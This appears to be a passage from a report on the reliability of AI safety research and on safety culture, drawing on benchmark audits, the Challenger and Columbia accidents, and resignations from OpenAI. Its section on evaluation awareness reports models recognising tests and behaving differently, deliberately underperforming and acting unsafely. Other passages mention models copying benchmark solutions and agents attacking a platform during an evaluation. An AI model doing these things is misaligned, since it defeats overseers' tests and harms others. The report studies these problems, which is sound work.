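| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

Ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true share of alignment papers with worst-case results could be one in six or two in three. The 40% also depends on the mix of papers in the sample, because all four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation and robustness reported worst-case results and none of the other six did. This split fits Navaie's suggestion that worst-case testing is concentrated among the researchers who specialise in it.

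Navaie puts most weight on the lack of independent verification, and argues that an upper limit of 27.8% means the practice cannot be common. That holds if the ten papers are a fair sample and the single coder made no mistakes. But a paper passed only if it cited an independent check of its own central claim, and other teams normally replicate a result after its publication, so the marker would miss those replications. The pilot also included no mainstream AI papers, so it can't show whether alignment researchers are more or less careful than their colleagues.

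The most favourable result was for limitations, where 90% of papers passed, though Navaie's criterion was easy to meet. A paper needed a substantive section on its limitations but did not have to estimate how much risk remained.

### A proposed code of research practice

Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles, abbreviated ECAISA, for people who publish research on AI safety and alignment. A paper scores 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper clearly meets a stated threshold. Scorers choose the lower score when in doubt. Navaie tried this rubric on eight influential papers, including those that introduced InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, two methods of training models to behave as intended. The last column averages Navaie's scores across four groups of papers.

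| Principle | What earns a score of 2 | Average over eight papers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for real scrutiny, or a justified plan for what is withheld | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Failures and null results, funding, privileged access, and a way to correct errors | 0 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures and baselines, with a robustness check suited to the claim | 1.00 |
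| Independent verification | A replication, an outside red-team exercise or a release designed for hostile checking | 0.63 |
| Care of research materials | Versioned, permanent and documented releases | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | A stated threat model, systematic attacks and a report of what worked | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions and unknowns, with a statement of remaining risk | 0 |
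| Decision relevance | A statement of what the result does and does not justify, and when to revisit it | 1.00 |

The requirements depend on how people will use a claim, much as integrity levels in aviation depend on the effect of a failure. Researchers exploring an early idea have to label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Those who claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe need an independent replication or hostile check, among other things. A claim used to justify a deployment has to satisfy all eight principles, unless the researchers document why publishing some material would be dangerous. In that case they can share the material with vetted outsiders or delay its release, but a committee has to approve this and state publicly that something is missing.

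None of the averages is above 1, the score for "partial". A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of the 24 scores. This is reasonable evidence that two people can apply the rubric similarly. The scores are weak evidence about alignment research as a whole, since Navaie chose the papers as illustrations and one person did most of the scoring.

Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published scores are 0 for the red-teaming papers, 0.75 for the RLHF papers, and 1 for the interpretability and robustness papers. The broader complaint about a lack of independent verification may still be fair, because a paper with strong internal checks and no outside ones scores 1 under the rubric.

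Nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more often correct. Navaie accepts this and calls the code a proposal that still needs validation, ending with a trial at a conference, funder or laboratory. Adoption would also be difficult, because a laboratory that paid for hostile replication of its own work would have a cost that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the practices and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for people who try to refute important claims. A lottery would decide which claims outsiders check, to discourage box-ticking.

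### Whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to

Better reporting would not help much if the tests were poor. A benchmark has construct validity if a high score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks selected from 46,114 conference papers. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers.

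Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", a common subject of alignment benchmarks. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many authors also used whatever questions were easily available, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

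Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points may well be due to chance. Researchers who skip this calculation can report a chance difference as progress.

Some of these figures depend on judgement. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that weak practice is widespread.

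### Errors in widely used benchmarks

In 2026 the organisations behind several leading benchmarks re-examined the questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model is given a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the code then passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each problem, and companies soon used it routinely to report progress.

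OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. The 59.4% applies only to these unusually hard problems, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

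OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers. It tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Flawed tests lower a model's score while leaked answers raise it, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

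That recommendation lasted about five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. Some tests were again too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

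The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so at least about 10 points must have come from broken ones. Copying could explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum user describes a separate audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The user reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

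FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

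To the field's credit, OpenAI and Epoch AI published these errors themselves, and OpenAI openly retracted its own advice. Still, SWE-bench Verified had been a standard measure for a year and a half by then, and expert review had not kept the errors out of it or FrontierMath. When a score is only used to rank models, an error of this size causes little more than embarrassment. But OpenAI also uses such results to make decisions under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If a flawed test understates what a model can do, the company may add safeguards too late.

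Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 on the weaknesses of tests of safety behaviour. Many of these tests send a single request and count refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, even though a person in distress may need a kind answer and directions to help. Such tests would also miss a model that refuses at first but gives way after several follow-up questions.

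Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This test is much harder to pass, because a model that went wrong in 1% of its replies, independently each time, would fail about 18% of twenty-reply conversations. Developers often use another AI model to mark the results, which adds another source of error. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that the marking model may rate a response containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

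### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A pressure valve, by contrast, behaves the same way on a test bench as in a plant if the conditions are the same. According to Navaie, high-reliability engineering largely does not face the possibility that a system will hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

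The error can go either way. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

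These scores show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, though this assumes that the models answered honestly. The real conversations in the study also came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic any one company sees.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested. In some cases the model was then more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding or removing such suspicions from a model's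 written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced suspicion had little effect on behaviour.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes overall, although one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. That difference is only a correlation, and the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, but decided that it was probably still expected to pour, and did so.

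Researchers can count a model's suspicions that it is being tested only when the model puts them into words. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 voiced this awareness in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. They also cite evidence that models that do not reason in writing voice it less than 1% of the time, but do not clearly behave as though they were unaware. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test.

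Evaluation awareness undermines the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that a model behaves in service much as it does in the test. If a model refuses 10,000 test requests because it recognises them as tests, another 100,000 of the same kind will not show how it behaves in service. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and that any safety case built on a recognisable test allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in service. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the organisation's evaluations were unreliable.

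## How safety culture works and how it fails

A worrying test result prevents an accident only if somebody reports it and somebody with authority acts on it. Both depend on what people in the organisation expect to happen when they speak up, delay a launch or admit a mistake.

### Why culture affects every safeguard at once

In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) separates individual accidents, in which people mostly hurt themselves or those nearby, from organisational accidents, in which a system with many safeguards fails and may harm people far away. He pictures the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes come from errors and rule-breaking by the people running the system, and these tend to close soon. Other holes come from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when holes in every slice line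 up.

The safeguards in a nuclear plant or an airliner are spread across many departments, so few things can weaken all of them together. James Reason thinks culture is the most likely to do so. In a poor culture, staff make more errors, managers create more lasting gaps in the safeguards (by cutting emergency training, for instance), and people leave known gaps open. He considers the last effect the most damaging. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said that "there was always something else more pressing".

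Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, independently of one another. All three then fail together once in a million demands. If a rush to finish raises each safeguard's failure rate to one in ten on one day in ten, each safeguard fails less than twice as often on average. But all three fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before. An inspector who examined the safeguards separately would see only the smaller increase.

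INSAG, the nuclear advisory group, wanted safety to be an "overriding priority", but Reason accepts that a company must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable "and still stay in business". He cites an estimate that oil exploration returns about 8% at very low risk, 12% at moderate risk and 15% at high risk, which gives companies a constant financial incentive to take more risk.

An organisation's rewards can matter more than its stated values. Between the 1860s and the 1880s, the Royal Navy promoted captains largely for how brightly their ships shone. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out.

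### The five parts of Reason's model

For practical purposes, Reason equates a safe culture with an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current hazards and the state of its defences. Staying informed is difficult when accidents are rare, because people tend to assume that nothing will go wrong. The organisation therefore has to learn from incidents, near misses and regular checks.

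That information has to come from a reporting culture, in which staff report problems, including their own mistakes. Reason draws on two aviation reporting systems, one run by NASA and the other by British Airways. Their designers recommend keeping reporters' identities confidential, separating the department that collects reports from the one that disciplines staff, making reports easy to file, and telling people quickly what came of them.

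People will still keep quiet if they expect unfair punishment, so Reason also asks for a just culture. He rejects a blanket "no blame" policy, because workers usually know who the reckless rule-breakers are and lose respect for managers who tolerate them. His example is a technician who misses a crack while inspecting an aircraft at night:

- One technician used the proper work stand and bright lights. He was unlucky and deserves no punishment.
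- Another walked underneath with a torch to save effort. He knowingly made an error more likely.
- A third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave. He broke the same rule as the second technician, but the company was mainly responsible.

Reason recommends a substitution test to tell such cases apart. Managers and the person's peers ask whether someone with similar training would probably have done the same in those circumstances. If so, punishing the person will not make the next inspection safer.

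TM Magazine's *How does safety culture come about* describes the remaining two parts of the model. A flexible culture lets an organisation adapt to hazards it did not anticipate, for instance by allowing a junior pilot to override a senior one in an emergency. A learning culture makes an organisation willing to put solutions into practice, so it would replace the broken work stand as well as record that it was broken.

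The right to stop work is of little use if managers reopen the argument each time someone uses it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how large internet companies deal with this in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. A team agrees in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure it will accept. If a service exceeds the budget, the company delays new features. Senior managers can usually override this rule, but the culture deliberately discourages overrides and requires a written review after each one. Unlike with many safety rules, the company has a financial incentive to follow this one, because it loses money when its service is down.

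It is plausible that reporting improves safety, but *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure*, a chapter in a book on just culture, calls the link between reporting, learning and safety almost an article of faith, with only modest systematic evidence. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report problems.

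### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers studied organisations that seemed to manage dangerous work unusually well, such as those running aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised these organisations' common features in five principles. Most of the practices below come from Kroll and colleagues, who discuss them more broadly as parts of a safety culture.

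| Principle | Meaning | Example of a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small anomalies as information about the system | A "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keep looking for explanations other than the convenient one | Giving a critic the time, information and standing to challenge safety claims |
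| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening where the work is done | Passing irregularities noticed by maintenance staff to the people who assess risk |
| Commitment to resilience | Be able to contain a failure and recover from it | Deliberately breaking parts of a live computer service to practise recovery |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Letting the specialist closest to a problem take over the decision during an emergency |

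*Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) gives an earlier version of the list, from 1999, whose fifth item was a preference for a loosely specified organisational structure. Replacing this item with one about expertise made the advice easier to follow.

The researchers mainly studied successful organisations, so they could not easily tell which habits produced the success, since an organisation that later failed might have had the same ones. Silbey notes that the literature's examples even included the space shuttle programme, in which NASA lost two shuttles.

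### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decisions that led to the accident as a normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm.

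The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, so the first damage violated the design specification. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, partly because they assumed a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first failed. NASA made a temporary fix or accepted the risk, and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls this first decision a turning point because it set a precedent for accepting the damage instead of eliminating it.

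When erosion appeared again, engineers could compare it with the earlier cases. Damage that had contradicted the design now seemed to confirm their prediction that the joint could survive it. Each safe return also enlarged what they called the experience base, which the Board compares to an elastic waistband, so they could accept slightly worse damage next time. Engineers understood what was happening to the seals but never found out why.

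The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan describes some as mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several with little or none. Others seemed weak, because they followed unusual conditions that people did not expect to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed routine. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, a shuttle returned with signs that hot gas had passed the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return.

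NASA's formal controls did not stop this process. From December 1982, NASA rated the O-rings "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure could destroy the vehicle and there was no backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that NASA had placed a constraint on launches in July 1985 after finding erosion of a second O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then regularly waived the constraint. The Columbia Board adds that NASA closed the problem in its tracking system the month before Challenger's last launch.

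The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. Thirty-four people discussed the recommendation by telephone for two and a half hours. Mulloy objected to the proposed minimum temperature of 53°F and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol then held a private discussion in which only the managers voted, and withdrew the recommendation. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

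NASA normally required people to show that a launch was safe, but these engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and NASA had never collected the data they needed. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, could only say that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

The space shuttle had launched successfully 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even if those flights had all been alike, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle would have been about 12% per flight. The safe returns were therefore weak evidence about the O-rings, and weaker still about a launch colder than any before. Managers and engineers, who believed they had followed every rule, relied on this record more than it justified.

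Vaughan and the Commission disagree about what to blame. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. Vaughan replies that people throughout NASA knew about the erosion. In her view, "structural secrecy" kept them from intervening. This is her term for the way an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is. Senior officials depended on project teams for their analysis, and uncertainties were lost as reports were shortened on the way up.

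Vaughan's account explains why replacing a few managers might not help. But she reconstructed it after a disaster, and normalisation of deviance is easier to recognise in hindsight than to use to predict accidents. Organisations tolerate many anomalies that never lead to an accident, and nobody holds an inquiry into those. NASA also grounded the shuttle for faults it considered serious, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its staff were not indifferent to danger in general.

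### What had returned by the time of Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and struck the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven people on board died. The original shuttle specification had not allowed for foam strikes, but NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem. Its engineers classified familiar strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

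In October 2002 an unusually large piece of foam from a space shuttle's external tank damaged a booster. Managers classified this loss lower than earlier ones from the same part of the tank, then postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

Managers also reversed the burden of proof again. Engineers assessing the strike wanted photographs of Columbia in orbit, and managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need". Without the photographs, the engineers could not show that the wing was dangerously damaged.

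NASA had made many changes after Challenger. It tracked anomalies, included engineers in more of its launch reviews and gave astronauts a larger role in management. But it did not fully carry out the Presidential Commission's recommendation for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. Each centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the programmes it was supposed to check. Under budget pressure, NASA later cut safety staff and relied more on contractors. The Board found one person holding at least three safety positions.

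The Board also blamed the White House and Congress, which had accepted ambitious plans for the shuttle while limiting the money for it. Better attitudes may not be enough without adequate funding, since a manager can welcome bad news and still lack the staff to investigate it.

Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its conclusions do not independently confirm her theory. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents. But the Presidential Commission had documented schedule pressure and the weakness of NASA's safety staff a decade before Vaughan published her study of Challenger.

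### Whether culture can prevent accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee. These systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others and leaves little time to intervene. Adding a safeguard may not solve the problem, because the safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

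Perrow also thought such systems needed two incompatible kinds of management. Local staff must be free to improvise when surprising interactions occur, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures. The high-reliability researchers reply that an organisation can do both by following a strict hierarchy in normal operation and letting local experts take over in an emergency, provided people have trained together. They also recommend overlapping responsibilities, so one person can catch another's mistake.

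A good safety record cannot settle this dispute, because Perrow does not claim that accidents must be frequent. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons. This was an especially favourable case for high-reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline, several layers of safeguards and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and it had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

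One of the dangerous incidents Sagan found happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which was meant to protect the weapons. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm ring as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

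Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that military organisations often protected their reputations instead of learning from such incidents. Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that people did catch the errors in time. But the officer at Volk Field was partly lucky, and the theory would be very hard to refute if every narrow escape counted as a success. Sagan's cases are good evidence that discipline and backups do not remove the danger, but they do not show how much a better culture would reduce it.

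### What surveys can measure

Researchers usually study safety culture across many workplaces by surveying employees. These surveys measure safety climate, the perceptions of safety that staff share at a particular time. A case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes a survey for air traffic control organisations. The survey measured, among other things, whether staff thought managers gave safety priority, whether colleagues worked together on safety and whether people felt safe reporting incidents. The researchers checked these categories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to vary together.

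Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find fewer injuries where the safety climate is better. In one of the best known, Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke (2009) found a correlation of about −0.4 between a work group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 16% of the variation. The link was much weaker when they used individual perceptions of the climate instead of the group's.

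The direction of cause is less clear. A bad climate may lead to injuries, but a group that has just had an injury may also rate its managers more harshly. Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur (2010) separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards, and found that past injuries predicted a group's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate still predicted injuries to some extent, and the most reliable predictor was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) gives more support to the idea that climate affects injuries, because it found a consistent link only in studies that measured climate first. Even in those studies, a third factor, such as better equipment or more money, could have improved both the climate and the injury rate.

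These studies mostly count ordinary workplace injuries, such as slips and falls, because catastrophes are too rare for such statistics. But injury rates can improve while the risk of a catastrophe remains high, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where an accident in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied heavily on personal injury rates and took their improvement as a sign that it was also controlling its process risks, such as explosions. An independent panel found that it was not controlling them.

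### The objection that "culture" is vague and blames staff

Silbey reviewed the literature on safety culture and found many competing definitions and survey methods that gave organisations little reliable guidance. Investigators can also reason in a circle, inferring a bad culture from an accident and then citing that culture as the accident's cause. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers can lose the rigour of the broader concept of culture when they narrow it to "safety culture".

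Silbey's more serious complaint is that talk of a shared culture can hide differences in what managers, engineers and workers want and in how much influence they have. Such talk often turns attention to the attitudes of the people with the least authority. BP, for example, named worker fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City accident, although managers had chosen to rely on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff.

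The term can also lead people to blame outsiders. After a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between countries. Eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors found hundreds of long-standing violations there.

People who blame safety culture for an accident can overlook a fault in the machine. This can happen even with Chernobyl, the accident that brought the term into the professional literature. Reason describes operators who disabled one safety system after another and had "never learned to be afraid". Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the reactor's design and the engineering culture around it, and stress that the operators said they had followed established procedures. INSAG itself moved some of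 the blame from the operators to the design in a revised report in 1992.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues apply these criticisms to AI. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests.) They warn that managers can't install a culture as they would an operating system. They also warn against making someone a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had no real control over. Their example is the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist and people are poor at supervising automation for long periods.

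But Kroll and colleagues keep the idea of safety culture, and recommend near-miss investigations, traceable decisions, protected reporting and critics with real influence. Experiments suggest that this influence matters, because a person told to play devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the dissent as a formality. James Reason responds similarly to the charge that safety culture is vague. He separates what an organisation is, including its members' beliefs, from what it has, such as its rules and reporting systems. Rules and systems are easier to change, and he expects new ways of working to gradually change beliefs.

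This reply works best when the practices give someone authority over management as well as staff. An outsider can check who funds the safety office, whether it can delay a launch and how often managers have overruled it, without first defining culture. It is less clear how much these practices would reduce AI accidents. Kroll and colleagues illustrate them mainly with failures in other industries and acknowledge that some, such as using diverse teams to notice more hazards, still need better evidence.

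## Safety culture in frontier AI companies: what the evidence shows

Outsiders rarely see an AI company decide whether to delay a launch or whether to look into an odd test result. Most of what they know about safety culture in these companies comes from people who have left and from reports on things that went wrong.

### David Robinson's case against OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

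David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argues that the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. In an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has other safeguards that stop this mistake from causing a disaster, and Robinson thinks AI companies lack comparable ones.

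Robinson's most specific claim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, is that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running reactors without a meltdown. This is better evidence than his general impression of carelessness, because OpenAI could refute it by naming such a person. It is still one employee's recollection, and a company could hire aviation engineers and then ignore them. Mowshowitz believes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic and Google do not hire such people either.

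Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson is not a programmer or a data scientist. He led the people who explained OpenAI's models and their risks to the public, so he was well placed to see what the safety tests had found before each launch, but less able to judge whether a particular technical safeguard was strong enough.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI is working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* gives the reply some support, reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because it was unreliable and often ignored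 instructions. But the reply doesn't address Robinson's point about expertise, because a company can hold back a model with obvious faults and still lack people who know how to look for less obvious ones.

Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with Robinson at OpenAI, accepted much of the criticism. In remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he agrees that professional safety practices from other fields have not taken root enough in AI safety. He thinks the practices that worked for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. He is agreeing about engineering practice, and does not say that OpenAI's culture is broken. Robinson also describes the need for better safety practices as new. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that companies should have prepared for more capable models before they had them.

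Robinson thinks borrowing from aviation would not be enough. He also asks for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, which he says researchers do not yet know how to do. Aviation engineers could help a company contain and monitor its models, but they have never had to certify a component that might behave differently because it detected that it was being tested.

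### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, watching for problems in use and strengthening safeguards in response. Robinson calls this trial and error. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He told Scott Simon in a radio interview carried by WBOI that it had worked well for chatbots, but that agents, which take actions in the world, need much more redundancy.

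The first part of this criticism is almost true by definition, since a company that waits for problems before it improves its safeguards will have some problems. The second part matters more, because expected harm can rise even while a company learns from its mistakes. If better safeguards halve the number of failures with each generation of models, but each failure does ten times as much harm as before, expected harm rises fivefold per generation.

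Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left in 2024, says he regrets helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up the launch without helping the company learn faster. He says he should have realised that the term would give "license to sloppiness".

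An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon told Brundage he had nothing to regret. In roon's view, iterative deployment was a massive success, and if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through it. Brundage answered that people use the term to mean very different things, and that he has no regrets if it just means getting some real-world experience.

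Roon's argument works better for chatbots than for the worst incident of 2026. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, so the danger emerged during a test rather than after a release. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by testing for longer before launch, and needs strong safeguards in place before the test begins.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* observes that older industries developed their safety practices through disasters that killed thousands of people. But a nuclear operator must now justify a reactor's safety before starting it up, and airlines investigate near misses as well as crashes. AI companies could learn from experience in this way, without relying mainly on the public to report problems.

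### What earlier departures add

Robinson's complaint resembles one made two years earlier by Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, when he resigned. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, according to The Next Web. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team received around 1–2%. If this is right, OpenAI gave the team no more than a tenth of what it had promised. This comparison is more informative than a former employee's opinion about priorities, though the lower figure comes from the magazine's reporting, not published accounts.

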